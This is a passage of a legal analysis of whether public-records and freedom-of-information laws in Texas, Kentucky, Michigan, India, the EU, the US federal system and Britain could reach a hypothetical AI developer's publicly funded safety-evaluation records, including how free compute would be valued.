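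The attorney general's rulings under the *Kneeland* test suggest that Guzman had a point about vague deliverables. The Texas Attorney General's *OR2001-2062* (2001) concluded that the Greater Fort Bend Economic Development Council was private, accepting its advice to local governments on policy and legislation as a specific, measurable service. In the same year the office found that the Round Rock Chamber of Commerce was a governmental body, because its contract neither restricted how it used the city's money nor imposed definite duties. In 1992 the office had held that the Dallas Museum of Art's services were too specialised to measure, and that the city was therefore supporting the museum. On that reasoning, the more unusual an organisation's expertise, the more likely it is to count as subsidised. That would be a problem for AI safety research, where few people can say in advance what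 a good result looks like.

Suppose that a nonprofit institute studies AI safety, gets a fifth of its income from the state of Texas and raises the rest from donors. The two readings would treat it like this:

| What the state pays for | Guzman's reading | Boyd's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-page report on one AI model, at a fixed price | Private | Private |
| Advice whenever officials ask, for a flat quarterly fee | Private, like any other consultant | Probably a governmental body, at least in part |
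| A yearly sum to continue the institute's own research | A governmental body only if it needs the money to do the work and acts as the equivalent of government | Probably a governmental body, at least in part |

Boyd's shared-purpose requirement matters most when the state pays for advice. If a commercial consultancy and an organisation that cared about the subject gave officials the same advice for the same flat fee, only the second would have to disclose its records, because the consultancy has no interest in the subject beyond its fee. Boyd drew a similar contrast between a law firm that a government hires for a lawsuit and a firm whose mission is to protect the environment.

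### The same line in other states and in Europe

Guzman cited courts in Indiana, South Carolina and North Dakota, and wrote that states with the same statutory phrase had unanimously protected ordinary vendors. Those courts agree on that rule, but in Indiana and South Carolina the organisation that had gone to court still had to open its records.

*Indianapolis Convention & Visitors Association v. Indianapolis Newspapers* (1991) concerned a nonprofit that used public and private money to promote Indianapolis as a convention site. Justice Krahulik wrote for the Indiana Supreme Court that selling "measured goods or services" to the government would not make a private body public, but the court still ruled against the association. A dissenting judge in the Indiana Court of Appeals (1990) had thought it was clearly "a contractor for services", citing its duty to report twice a year on its promotional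 work. The chief justice later counted the case as a win for public access, according to the National Freedom of Information Coalition's *Indiana Supreme Court gets mixed reviews in records-access issue*. Houston's Partnership did similar work and reported four times a year, so it might have lost in Indiana too.

*Weston v. Carolina Research and Development Foundation* (1991) gives the best practical reason for distinguishing general support from payment for specific services. The foundation managed money and property for the University of South Carolina. The South Carolina Supreme Court reasoned that when a public body buys something, its own records show what it paid and what it received, but when it transfers a block of money to a related organisation, only that organisation's records show how the money was spent. The court therefore required the foundation to open its records, but said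 that ordinary suppliers would not have to open theirs.

North Dakota's highest court worded the rule more favourably for sellers. In *Adams County Record v. Greater North Dakota Association* (1995), a case about a statewide business group, it wrote that an organisation is not supported by public funds when there is "a bargained-for exchange of value". Indiana's version depends on measured quantities, which suits goods such as paper and pencils. North Dakota's wording more easily covers a contract for a year of research at an agreed price, because the parties can bargain over research without measuring it.

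In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on which payments to a university count as public financing, in a dispute between the University of Cambridge and the British Treasury. The case was about procurement law, which can require a body to hold open tenders if the state provides most of its finance. The judges held that a payment counts as public financing only if the payer gets nothing specific in return. Research grants and the tuition fees that local authorities paid for students therefore counted. Payments for contract research, consultancy and conferences did not, even where the work overlapped with what the university did anyway.

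The approach in *University of Cambridge* solves a problem with Boyd's wording. He contrasted specific services with "general or unrestricted" payments, but most research grants are restricted to a particular project. Under *University of Cambridge*, such a grant is still support, because the funder is not buying the results for its own use. The European judges also accepted that a university might depend on its research contracts, but they considered this the normal dependence of a business on its customers.

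Guzman's opinion is less clear about sellers that depend on government customers. She noted that courts elsewhere protect vendors even when a government contract is their only income. But in answering Boyd, she suggested that a corporation with one division "wholly funded by government contracts" might be supported in part by public funds. Both a company that sells only to the state and someone requesting its records could therefore cite her opinion.

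### What Texas changed afterwards

The Texas legislature has not rewritten the phrase that divided the court. As of July 2026, its *Government Code* still covers any part of an organisation that public funds support "in whole or in part". Legislators have instead named particular kinds of organisation, adding privately run prisons under state contract and the managers of the Alamo, the historic mission in San Antonio. *H.B. No. 2388* (2025) proposed adding certain organisations made up mainly of similar local governments, but the 2026 code has no such category.

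An economic development organisation now falls outside the law if it receives less than $1 million a year from any single state agency or local government. Houston paid the Partnership $785,000 in four quarterly payments, so on those figures the Partnership would not need to argue about the meaning of "supported". Larger recipients can qualify for the exclusion if, among other conditions, they track public money separately and publish quarterly reports on their public work.

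These changes came from the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 943* (2019), which also made government contracts easier to inspect. It opened "contracting information," which includes bids, contract terms, and messages between a public body and a contractor about the contractor's performance. The public body cannot withhold a contract's total price or a progress report as a trade secret, though other exemptions may still apply.

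A private company with a public contract for goods or services worth at least $1 million must keep the contracting information and hand it over when the public body needs it to answer a request. The contract must include a warning that the public body can end the agreement if the company knowingly refuses. The company remains private, and nobody can use the 2019 rules to request its other files.

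### Company A's grant and contract

Texas counts only money from the state and its local governments as "public funds", so a federal grant, such as an award from the Genesis Mission, would not by itself bring a company under this part of Texas law. Company A's payments come from Texas.

Company A remains private under both readings despite its $100 million contract. It sells the state a product that it also sells to others, and the contract brings in 5% of its income, a smaller share than the Partnership received from Houston. Boyd would want the payments to match something definite, such as access for a stated number of employees. A vague promise to "advance the state's AI goals" would have been riskier under the attorney general's older approach. In a 1979 ruling on the North Texas Commission, a regional promotion group, the office found that one such clause amounted to support even if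 the rest of the contract was an ordinary purchase.

Because the contract is a purchase worth more than $1 million, the 2019 rules apply to it. If Company A sent the agency safety results to show that the model met the contract's requirements, those results would be contracting information. The biology file is not contracting information, because the team compiled it for the company's own use and never sent it to the agency.

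Under Guzman's reading, the $15 million grant does not support Company A as a whole, because a company with an income of $2 billion could replace it or do without it. Under Boyd's reading, the grant probably does support Company A in part, because it subsidises the company's own testing and the state does not receive the tests as a product. The shared-purpose requirement is probably met as well, because Company A and the state both want to know whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon, and each would presumably want this without the grant.

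This leaves a gap in Texas law. The 2019 rules make the paperwork for large purchases public, but the duty to hand over records from the company's own files applies only to contracts for goods and services. The public would need a grant recipient's books to learn how it used the money, as the South Carolina judges saw, and the 2015 ruling keeps those books closed if the recipient is rich enough. A struggling charity with a small grant may therefore have to disclose more than a wealthy company with a much larger one.

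### The biology team on its own

Requesters have a narrower argument, based on a footnote in the majority opinion. In it, Guzman accepted that public funds might sustain one division of a private organisation but not the whole, and wrote that the division "may be subject" to disclosure. The court did not apply this idea because the Partnership had not kept its public and private money separate. Company A's grant pays for about 83% of the biology team's $18 million budget, so the team is an obvious candidate for this argument.

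Much depends on whether a court would consider only the team's budget or also the money Company A could spend to replace the grant. If the grant ended and nothing replaced it, the team would have $3 million a year and could not do similar work. Company A could make up the difference with less than 1% of its income. Guzman did not say which comparison matters. If the parent company's wealth counts, her footnote would almost never apply to a division of a profitable company, which is a good reason to look at the division's own budget. But if Company A needed the tests before it could release a model, it would probably pay for them itself, so the tests would not depend on public money.

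To settle the point, a court might look at whether Company A ran biology tests before it had the grant, and how large the team was then. If the company told the state in its application that it could not do the work without public money, that would be strong evidence for a requester.

Even so, the team would probably stay private in Texas. Guzman required a private organisation to act as the equivalent of government, and a team that tests its own employer's products doesn't obviously do that. Boyd dropped this requirement and set no minimum share of funding, so under his reading the team would probably be a governmental body.

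A ruling against the team would not make all of Company A's records public. The attorney general ruled that the Dallas Museum of Art did not have to release records about a collection it owned, even though the city owned the building and paid half of the museum staff's salaries. The city's help with the building and overheads was too remote from that collection. Company A would be most likely to have to disclose the test designs and transcripts that the grant paid for, and much less likely to have to disclose records of how executives decided to release a model or how engineers trained it.

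Company A's accounting could therefore affect the result in opposite directions under the two opinions. Under Boyd's, a company that mixes its public and private money may be unable to show that the support reached only one team, and could have to disclose more of its records. Under Guzman's, mixing the money may make it harder for a requester to show that any one team depends on public funds. Mixing funds is not necessarily a complete defence, however. In *Kneeland*, the NCAA pooled its income, yet Politz accepted that its investigators received some public money. He kept their files closed because the universities got services in return.

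### Milestone grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions

Governments often use agreements that combine features of a grant and a purchase. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, federal agencies must use a procurement contract when they mainly want to acquire something for the government's own benefit or use. They use a grant or cooperative agreement when they mainly want to support work that serves a public purpose. This is close to the distinction the state judges drew, but an agency's choice of instrument would not bind a state court, and Boyd's point about labels applies here too.

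A milestone-based grant pays the recipient in stages as it reaches agreed goals. In 2023, for example, the Department of Energy chose eight fusion companies, including Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for a programme that pays them after they meet technical milestones. If Texas replaced Company A's yearly grant with five payments of $3 million, each due when the biology team finished a set of tests, Company A could argue that it was selling a specific service because each payment was tied to a measurable event.

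Paying by milestone is only weak evidence of a purchase, because the state would still receive nothing for its own use. Each milestone determines when the state pays, and the company keeps the tests. The payments would look more like a purchase if each milestone were the delivery of a report that state health officials needed for emergency planning. The schedule would matter less under Guzman's reading, because a recipient that does not depend on the money stays private whether the state pays in stages or all at once.

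In a cooperative agreement, officials expect to take a substantial part in the funded work. They might help choose which biological threats the team studies, or approve each stage before the next begins. Their involvement makes it easy to show the shared purpose that Boyd required, and it also counts towards treating the company as part of government under the functional-equivalent test. For a company that wants to stay private, a cooperative agreement is therefore probably riskier than an ordinary grant of the same size.

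Other transaction agreements are the hardest to classify as a group, because agencies use them for both research and prototypes. A research agreement in which the government and the company share the costs can closely resemble a grant, while a prototype agreement usually looks more like a purchase, since the government is paying for something it wants to try. Under most of the state courts' tests, the payments in the Defense Department's prototype agreement with OpenAI would probably count as payment for specific services.

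A single agreement can also combine general support with payment for specific services. Texas might pay Company A $30 million to build a prototype for a state agency and, under the same agreement, to improve the safety tests it runs on all its models. A court could classify the whole agreement by its main purpose, or it could separate the two payments. If the testing money went to the biology team and the prototype money went elsewhere, the statute's phrase "part, section, or portion" would allow a court to consider the team alone. If all $30 million went into one budget, it would be hard to tell how much of the team's work the state had supported. The state could avoid that problem by buying the prototype and funding the tests under separate agreements.

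## How much support counts, and how to value free compute

The Texas judges disagreed about what public money must do for an organisation before it counts as support. Laws in Kentucky, Michigan and India depend more on how much of an organisation's money comes from government. A court applying a threshold still has to decide which payments to count and what total to compare them with, even though a threshold looks easier to apply than the word "supported". Free computing time is especially hard to value because nobody is billed for it.

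### Kentucky's 25% rule

Under the Kentucky Legislature's *Definitions for KRS 61.870 to 61.884*, a private body becomes a public agency if, in any fiscal year, at least 25% of the funds it spends in Kentucky come from state or local authorities. Federal money does not count, nor do payments for goods or services under a contract that the body won through public competitive procurement. A body that reaches 25% has to open to the public only the records that relate to work funded by state or local money.

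Legislators added the procurement exclusion in 2012. Before that, the rule covered ordinary contractors, such as Utility Management Group, whose only known income came from a water district and a city. According to a court opinion on FindLaw, the state attorney general, who reviews refused records requests, ordered the company to give its records to Pike County. The company challenged the order.

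Kentucky's exclusion for public procurement is narrow. In 2013 a newspaper requested the records of the Bluegrass Industrial Foundation, a nonprofit that promoted industry around Lexington and rented offices to a public agency. The rent equaled 74% to 87% of the foundation's yearly spending. The foundation argued that rent was an ordinary commercial payment and that counting it would expose the accounts of private landlords across the state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *14-ORD-003* (2014) conceded that legislators might not have had landlords in mind. But the foundation had to answer the request because the lease had not come through public procurement and the statute made no exception for leases. A Texas court would almost certainly have treated the rent as payment for a specific service.

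The same decision called it irrelevant whether an organisation does government work. Company A therefore lacks the protection it has in most other states, and the only remaining question is whether it receives enough public support.

If Company A were based entirely in Kentucky and spent about as much as it earned, its $15 million grant would make up 0.75% of its spending there. Suppose instead that only its biology team and a small sales office were in Kentucky, and that they spent $40 million a year. The grant would then make up 37.5% of the company's spending in the state, and the company would be a public agency. The grant alone would make it one as long as it spent no more than $60 million a year in Kentucky. The biology file relates to work that the state funds, so as a public agency Company A would have to release it unless an exemption applied.

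The $100 million contract would count only if the state had awarded it without competition. Even then, Company A could try to show that it spent the money outside the state, for example on engineers based elsewhere. The attorney general left that defence open to the Bluegrass foundation, but thought it unlikely to help an organisation founded to serve central Kentucky.

### More than half in Michigan

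Michigan's *MCL 15.232* covers any body that is "primarily funded by or through state or local authority". The leading case on the meaning of "primarily" is the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Kubick v. Child & Family Services of Michigan, Inc* (1988). A mother had asked the charity that supervised her daughters' foster care for its files on the family. Government money made up between 39.9% and 41.8% of the charity's funding over three years, more than any other source. The judges declined to set an exact percentage, but held that less than half could not be primary funding. The EU's Court of Justice similarly read "for the most part" as more than half in *University of Cambridge*.

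The mother also pointed out that the charity's Upper Peninsula office got 75% to 85% of its funding from government. The judges refused to divide one corporation into parts, so the biology team's 83% would not help a requester in Michigan. If Company A moved the team into a subsidiary, a court would probably have to consider the subsidiary's funding by itself, which gives the company a reason to keep the team where it is.

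Michigan courts do not count fees for services as public funding, whether or not the seller won the work through competition. In *Harvey Haney v Michigan Townships Association* (2019), about 60% of the association's revenue came from membership dues, and most of its members were townships. Haney argued that the dues were really a subsidy for lobbying. The court treated the dues as payment for services, relying on a 1998 decision that "funded" means receiving a grant or subsidy. Company A's contract would not count under the same reasoning.

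Requesters have had more success arguing about which grants to count, and when. In *Sclafani v. Domestic Violence Escape* (2003), a domestic violence shelter got more than 60% of its budget from government grants, but no single grant reached half. The court added the grants together, partly because officials could otherwise avoid the law by splitting the money between agencies. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the grants were really fees. The shelter's funders included federal and Wisconsin agencies, and the opinion did not separate their money from Michigan's.

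A Michigan appeals court held in *Jackson v. Eastern Michigan University Foundation* (1996) that public funding is measured at the time of the request. The university had set up the foundation to manage its gifts, provided more than half of the foundation's early funding, and then transferred its whole $7.7 million endowment to it. The trial judge considered the foundation private because the university expected it to become self-sustaining by 1999, but the appeals court reversed that decision. Under this rule, a start-up in Michigan could not escape disclosure by forecasting future sales.

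A constitutional challenge could undo the Michigan rule. The Michigan Attorney General once concluded that the clause was void because the legislature had passed it in breach of the state constitution. The courts have applied it anyway. Haney raised an argument under the same section of the constitution, but the court did not need to decide it.

### "Substantially financed" in India

India's Right to Information Act 2005 sets no percentage threshold for public funding. It covers bodies that the government owns, controls or substantially finances, and non-governmental organisations "substantially financed, directly or indirectly by funds provided by the appropriate Government". The wording is not limited to charities, so a requester could argue that a company is a "body".

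The main early decision is the Supreme Court of India's *Thalappalam Ser. Coop. Bank Ltd. v. State of Kerala* (2013). It followed an official circular declaring that the Right to Information Act applied to every cooperative society in Kerala. The judges held that subsidies, grants and privileges alone are not enough. The organisation must practically run on the money and "would struggle to exist" without it. Schemes that benefit a whole sector, such as deposit guarantees, did not count as substantial financing. A private school that got 95% of its funding from the state might qualify.

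A group of colleges and a school in Chandigarh argued that they were private because less than half of their money came from government. The Supreme Court of India rejected this argument in *D.A.V. College Trust and Management Society v. Director of Public Instructions* (2019). Grants had covered between 40% and 45% of their spending in the years the judges examined. The judges wrote that "substantial" funding means a large portion, not necessarily a majority. They also gave weight to what the money paid for. The state covered 95% of the colleges' staff salaries, and the judges considered teaching the essential part of a college, unlike its hostels or auditorium.

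The judgment included two examples to show why percentages can mislead. A small organisation with capital of 10,000 rupees that receives a 5,000-rupee grant is not substantially financed, even though the grant is half of its capital. An organisation that receives hundreds of crores of rupees may be substantially financed even if the money is less than half of its funding. (A crore is ten million.)

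These examples make the size of a grant matter regardless of its share of an organisation's resources, which fits poorly with the 2013 decision. Company A's grant and compute award together come to several hundred crore rupees, so a requester could cite the second example. But the 2019 judges also said that an organisation counts if its functioning depends on government finance, and Company A could easily survive without the grant or the compute. An Indian court would probably still consider the company private, since less than 3% of its resources is hard to describe as a large portion.

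### Whether free compute counts as funds

In Kentucky, free compute probably does not count. The statute compares how much a body spends in the state with how much of that spending comes from public money. A company that uses free hours on a state supercomputer receives no money and spends none. The attorney general read the statute literally to include rent, and the same literal approach would leave out computing time. If the state instead gave the company $40 million to rent the same computing time from a commercial provider, the money would count when the company spent it in Kentucky.

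Texas law also uses the term "public funds", and Guzman relied on a dictionary that defines funds as "available pecuniary resources", or money. She was ruling out meanings of "supported" unrelated to money and did not consider gifts in kind. The dictionary definition of "support" she adopted includes serving as a source of supply, such as fuel or raw material. A requester could therefore argue that the state bought the computers with public funds and that the developer runs on them. This argument would be new, and the law would still cover the developer only if it acted as the equivalent of government.

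Michigan's wording leaves more room to count free compute, because the statute refers to a body being "funded" and the courts define that as receiving a grant or subsidy. Free compute is a subsidy in the ordinary sense of the word. The statute also covers bodies funded "through" a public authority, which might include those that received computing time that a technology company donated and a state programme handed out.

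The Indian decisions help a requester most. In 2019 the Supreme Court of India gave the example of a hospital or school that gets city land free or at a heavy discount. The discount can itself be substantial financing, especially if the institution could not have been founded without it. Free computing time is similar. For a start-up whose main work is training a model, it may also cover the essential part of that work, as the state's salary grants did for the colleges.

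However, the government could cite the 2013 decision. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, offers subsidised computing time to many eligible users, so it looks like a scheme for a whole sector. An award of thousands of chips to one chosen developer looks more like the land. Neither decision draws a line between general help and finance for a particular body, and a court would have to look at how the government selected the recipients.

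Kentucky, Michigan and Texas count only state and local support towards their thresholds, but the largest public compute programmes are national. If a start-up trains its model on a federal supercomputer, that support does not count in any of the three states, unless a Michigan court accepted that it came "through" a state body.

### Pricing the same hours

If compute does count, a court needs a value for it, but recipients often pay nothing. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource began giving researchers free computing time in 2024, some of it donated by technology companies. In 2025, the EU's AI Factories began offering start-ups and small companies free time on public supercomputers. Britain's Sovereign AI fund also gives computing time to start-ups. The IndiaAI Mission charges for time, but said in 2025 that it would cover up to 40% of the cost for eligible users.

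There are three obvious ways to put a value on such an award:

- The market price is what the company would have paid a commercial provider for the same hours.
- The marginal cost is what the government spends to run the machines for those extra hours, mostly on electricity and staff.
- The subsidy alone is the market price minus whatever the company paid.

The subsidy is the market price minus whatever the programme charges, so the two methods give the same figure when the time is free. Marginal cost gives a lower figure because it excludes the purchase of the machines, which is most of the expense.

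The table compares Company A with a start-up that receives the same computing time and has $30 million a year in cash income, all of it private. It assumes that the time counts as funding, that its marginal cost is a fifth of the market price, and that a programme that charges for time gives a 40% discount. Each percentage is public support divided by the sum of cash income and the value of the compute. Company A's figures include its grant but not its contract.

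| Valuation | Value of the compute | Company A's public share | Start-up's public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price, time given free | $40 million | 2.7% | 57% |
| Subsidy alone, time sold at 40% off | $16 million | 1.5% | 35% |
| Marginal cost, time given free | $8 million | 1.1% | 21% |

How the free compute is valued makes no difference to Company A, because even at full value it adds only about 2 percentage points to the company's public share. Including the contract would bring the total to 7.6%. The valuation does matter for the start-up, which is above both the Kentucky and Michigan thresholds at market price and below both at marginal cost. If the start-up buys the compute time at a discount, it is above Kentucky's 25% but well short of half.

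Market price seems the best measure for a public-records law, because it reflects what the public gave up and what the company would otherwise have had to pay. US federal audit rules similarly require recipients to record donated property at its fair market value when they receive it or at a value the agency supplies. But a start-up given $40 million of computing time might fairly object that it would never have bought that much, and would have trained a smaller model if it had been paying.

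The valuation date can also change the result. The Indian judges said that courts should value discounted land both when the government allots it and when the dispute arises, which usually favours the requester because city land gains value. Computing time usually loses value, since an hour on a particular chip gets cheaper as newer chips appear. By the time anyone makes a request, the company may have used all its hours and have only the trained model left, which could be worth far more than the hours or almost nothing.

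### Which developers cross the thresholds

Small developers meet thresholds based on share with much less support than large ones. If compute counted as funding, the start-up would reach 25% with an award worth $10 million and pass 50% with one worth more than $30 million. Company A, with its grant included, would need about $647 million of free compute to reach 25% and almost $2 billion to reach 50%. No programme described here offers a single company nearly that much. Even Sovereign AI's maximum of one million GPU-hours would be worth only $2 million to $4 million at a rental price of $2 to $4 an hour.

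Private investment also keeps many start-ups below the thresholds. If the start-up in the table raised another $100 million from investors and spent it in the same year, its public share at market price would fall from 57% to about 24%, just below Kentucky's threshold. Kentucky measures spending, so investors' money would count once the company spent it. In Michigan, a court would have to decide whether money from selling shares is part of a company's "total funding". The developers most likely to cross a threshold are therefore nonprofits, university spin-outs and young companies that rely on public programmes because private investors have not yet backed them.

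Kentucky is an exception, because a large developer with a small local office can cross the threshold there. A requester would have to find a state grant that was large compared with the company's local spending, and Company A could stay below the threshold by moving more staff to the state or taking the grant elsewhere.

A start-up can also outgrow the duty to disclose. Suppose it trains a model on public compute one year, and by the next year the award has ended and its sales have reached $200 million. Under Michigan's rule, a request in the second year would fail, even if it asked only for safety evaluations from the year of the award. The public would also have no right to see evaluations of the company's later models, which would probably be more capable. A requester in India might have a better chance by arguing that the company could not have started without the state's help, because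 the judges in the land example counted help with founding an institution even after the state's share of its funding had fallen.

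## When a company's evaluation becomes a government record

Someone who cannot make Company A answer a records request can instead request the file from an agency that has a copy. That request can succeed only if the copy counts as an agency record. Congress passed FOIA without defining the term, and the leading decision on its meaning came from a dispute over a federally funded medical safety study.

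### The diabetes study

In 1959 a group of private doctors and scientists formed the University Group Diabetes Program to compare five diabetes treatments. Twelve clinics around the country followed more than 1,000 patients for five to eight years, and a centre at the University of Maryland coordinated the work. The study produced more than 55 million records. All of its funding, about $15 million between 1961 and 1978, came from one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW).

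In 1970 the researchers reported that tolbutamide, a diabetes pill, increased patients' risk of dying from heart disease. They later reported a similar increase in heart disease with another drug, phenformin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also belonged to HEW, advised doctors to limit their use of tolbutamide and proposed warning labels for both drugs. In 1977 HEW suspended its approval of phenformin, partly because of the study.

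Many doctors disputed the findings. An association of diabetes doctors, the Committee on the Care of the Diabetic, asked the researchers for the raw data so it could check their work. The researchers refused, so the association made a FOIA request to HEW. The department had the right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of them, but had never done either.

The government had seen very little of the data. The NIH institute had hired the Biometric Society, a private scientific organisation, to assess the study. Its reviewers looked at some of the raw data and reported in 1974 that the results were "mixed" but "moderately strong". They gave none of the data to the government. The FDA later copied a small sample for its own audit and released it. The remaining dispute was about the records no agency had copied.

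### Why the data stayed private

In *Forsham v. Harris*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two against the doctors. They had argued that the government had funded and supervised the study, that it could have taken the data at any time, and that the FDA had relied on the findings. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that none of these made the data agency records.

The government's funding and supervision did not meet the control test, so they did not make the researchers an agency. Rehnquist saw no reason why the same support should subject their files to disclosure indirectly, as HEW records. The documents also belonged to the researchers, because HEW had given them a grant rather than bought the data.

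Rehnquist's most influential conclusion was that FOIA covers records an agency has "in fact obtained", and that an unused right to obtain them is not enough. A broader rule could reach an enormous number of private documents, because federal agencies have a legal right to see the files of taxpayers, employers and others. The NIH institute in this case alone had about 18,000 research grants outstanding. Rehnquist also reasoned that ordering HEW to collect the data would in effect make it create a record, which FOIA does not require of agencies.

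He then briefly addressed the FDA's reliance on the findings. Reliance can help show that a document an agency already has is an agency record, but it cannot make up for the agency never having had the document. The published report was different because HEW had a copy. In *What is an "Agency Record?"* (1980), the Department of Justice told officials that the report was an agency record but the data behind it were not.

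Rehnquist relied partly on FOIA's exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which protects only information "obtained from a person". He reasoned that if FOIA also covered documents that had never left a company's offices, Congress would presumably have protected the secrets in those too. Justice William Brennan, who dissented, was unconvinced. He could not imagine his own approach putting a company's trade secrets at risk unless the company had submitted them, because the government would otherwise have no claim on them.

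### Brennan's dissent

Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had missed the combined force of the three claims by considering them separately. He proposed weighing how important a record is to understanding what the government did, and how closely an agency is connected to the record. That connection would depend on who prompted the work, who paid for it, how closely officials supervised it and how much control they kept over the results.

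Brennan thought the diabetes data easily qualified as government records. According to the doctors, the NIH had started the project, taken responsibility for its research plan and supervised it through an advisory board. The FDA had also taken one side in a bitter medical dispute, and nobody could judge whether it was right without seeing the data. Brennan worried that agencies would hand more and more work to outside organisations, and that the public would lose access to the evidence behind government decisions.

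The FDA's decision on phenformin supports Brennan on the importance of the data. In 1978 the head of the agency ordered the drug off the market. He agreed that the study's reliability as evidence was doubtful because the underlying data were not available. But he also said his decision did not substantially depend on the study, which weakens Brennan's claim that the government had relied on it completely.

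Under Brennan's approach, researchers who accept a grant could not be sure whether their files were open to the public, because that would depend partly on what officials later did with the findings. The majority's rule is much easier to apply, since an agency usually knows whether it has a document.

Company A's biology file would be a doubtful case even under Brennan's approach. The grant pays for most of the team's work, but the company decided to test its models, chose the tests and uses the results itself. The request would be stronger if officials had designed the tests and cited the results when deciding whether to restrict a model.

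### Created or obtained, and under the agency's control

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) set out the rule courts now use. Tax Analysts, a publisher, wanted copies of federal court decisions on tax, which were not secret, but court clerks ignored or delayed about a quarter of its requests. The Justice Department had copies because it represented the government in the cases, but it refused to supply them.

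Eight of the nine justices sided with the publisher. Marshall, who had joined Brennan's dissent nine years earlier, wrote the opinion. A document is an agency record if it meets two conditions:

- An agency created or obtained the document.
- The agency controlled the document at the time of the FOIA request.

Control here means that the document came into the agency's possession "in the legitimate conduct of its official duties". That excludes an employee's private papers and some documents that are merely on the premises. In another 1980 case, the Court held that notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls as a White House adviser did not become State Department records when he moved them to his office there, because the department had never filed or used them.

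The Justice Department argued that it did not control the tax decisions, because judges could still change them. It also argued that a document from an outside source should count as an agency record only if its author had prepared it mainly for agencies to rely on. Marshall rejected both arguments, because agencies can seldom alter what other people send them and FOIA has no test for an author's purpose. So a company could not keep the government's copy of a safety report private on the ground that it wrote the report only for its own board.

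Three other points in the opinion matter for safety evaluations. In a dispute, the agency must prove that a document is not its record. It cannot refuse a request on the ground that the document is available elsewhere. A restriction on disclosure, such as a confidentiality rule, affects whether an exemption applies but not whether the agency controls the document.

A request can still fail if it comes too late, because an agency does not have to recover a document that it gave away before anyone asked for it. The justices did not decide what should happen if officials send a file elsewhere because they expect a request.

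Lower courts have since developed the idea of control. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA lists four factors that the federal appeals court in Washington considers:

- whether the document's creator intended to keep control of it
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely
- how far agency staff have read or relied on it
- how far the agency has made it part of its own files

The creator's intent is an awkward factor to keep after *Tax Analysts*, since Marshall refused to consider why an author wrote a document. Intending to keep control of a document differs from having a purpose in writing it, but a company can easily claim that intent afterwards. The appeals court says the factors are not a formula, and it has often treated the agency's actual use of a document as decisive.

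Companies have some room to keep control of a document by contract. In 1996 a court held that a legal database the Justice Department used under licence was not an agency record, because the licence denied the department control. In 2011 another court reached the same result for a report that a contractor had restricted and that the Department of Energy had neither relied on nor filed. But in 1990 a court treated documents the FDA had received as agency records, although an FDA rule let submitters take them back. Restrictions seem to help a company most when officials have made little use of the document.

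### The Reed Report

The closest precedent for an AI developer's safety evaluation is the Reed Report, several hundred pages of internal studies that General Electric compiled in 1975. The Reed Report criticised the design and safety of the company's own boiling-water reactor. General Electric kept it private, but some employees mentioned it to Congress.

In 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was considering a licence for Black Fox, a planned power plant that would use General Electric reactors. An outside party in the proceeding wanted to question the company's witnesses about the report, and the Commission's licensing board subpoenaed it. General Electric opposed the subpoena but then compromised, giving the parties' lawyers excerpts under a protective order and letting the board have the whole report in confidence.

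Citizens' groups requested the report under FOIA, and in 1980 the Commission decided to release it. General Electric asked for the report back the next day and sued when the Commission refused.

In *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), Posner wrote for a federal appeals court that General Electric's report was an agency record because the Commission had demanded and received it for use in an official proceeding. This was true even though the company had supplied it in confidence, the board had made limited use of it, and the Black Fox project later collapsed. Posner also accepted the Commission's refusal to return the report. If companies could withdraw documents whenever someone requested them, they could remove the evidence behind a public decision.

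Posner's ruling left open whether the public could read the report. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *General Elec. Co. v. NRC*, the appeals court sent the case back to the Commission to gather more evidence on one point.

Public funding decided neither this result nor the one in *Forsham*. The diabetes data stayed private even though the government had paid for the entire study, and the Reed Report became an agency record because a regulator obtained it.

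### Records that contractors and grant recipients keep

Agencies often pay companies to store their files. In 2007 Congress clarified that FOIA covers these files, extending the definition of a record to include information that a government contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". If a testing institute keeps its transcripts with a commercial storage company under such a contract, the institute must search for them there.

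The 2007 amendment does not require disclosure of the contractor's own business records. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a wireless company's records were not Small Business Administration records, because there was no evidence that the agency had closely supervised how the company produced or managed them.

An agency can also control records that a contractor created, if it directs the work closely enough. In 1996 the appeals court in Washington held that data tapes counted as Department of Health and Human Services records under FOIA, although a contractor had made and kept them. The court found that the department had "constructive control" of the tapes because it had supervised the contractor so extensively.

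That decision could matter if the institute hired Company A to test other developers' models. If the institute wrote the test designs, supervised the testing and decided what Company A could do with the results, the transcripts might be agency records even if they never left Company A's servers. Company A's existing contract does not raise this issue because the government has no part in the tests.

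The federal grant rules now reflect the result in *Forsham*. Under 2 CFR 200.338, *Restrictions on public access to records*, FOIA does not apply to records that remain under a grant recipient's control, except as section 200.315 requires for certain research data. That exception carries out a 1998 change in the law. Once the recipient gives a record to a federal agency, FOIA generally applies to it.

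Section 200.338 also bars an agency from restricting public access to a recipient's records about the grant. The exceptions are protected personal information and sensitive material that either would have been exempt from release if the agency held it or falls under federal controls on unclassified information. Where this rule applies, Company A would be largely free to publish the biology file, though officials could try to restrict the most dangerous parts. Agencies can choose whether to apply these grant rules to companies, but under *Forsham* the records would stay outside FOIA either way.

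### Information held on behalf of a British public authority

British law uses a broader definition. Under section 3 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority holds information if it has the information for its own purposes, or if someone else holds it "on behalf of" the authority. For example, if a government department pays a research firm to collect data that the contract says belong to the department, the public can request the data from the department even if only the firm has a copy.

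The same section can also exclude files that an authority holds only on behalf of someone else. If Company A left an encrypted file in the institute's safe purely for storage, the institute would probably hold it on the company's behalf, and the public could not request it. The institute could no longer claim this once it began using the file in its own work.

Whether a public authority holds information depends less on physical possession than on the authority's connection to the information. A campaign group opposed to animal experiments asked Newcastle University for information from research licences that the government had issued to individual scientists. The university argued that it did not hold the information, but in 2011 a British appeal tribunal ruled that it did. The tribunal treated "hold" as an ordinary English word, without technical rules about ownership.

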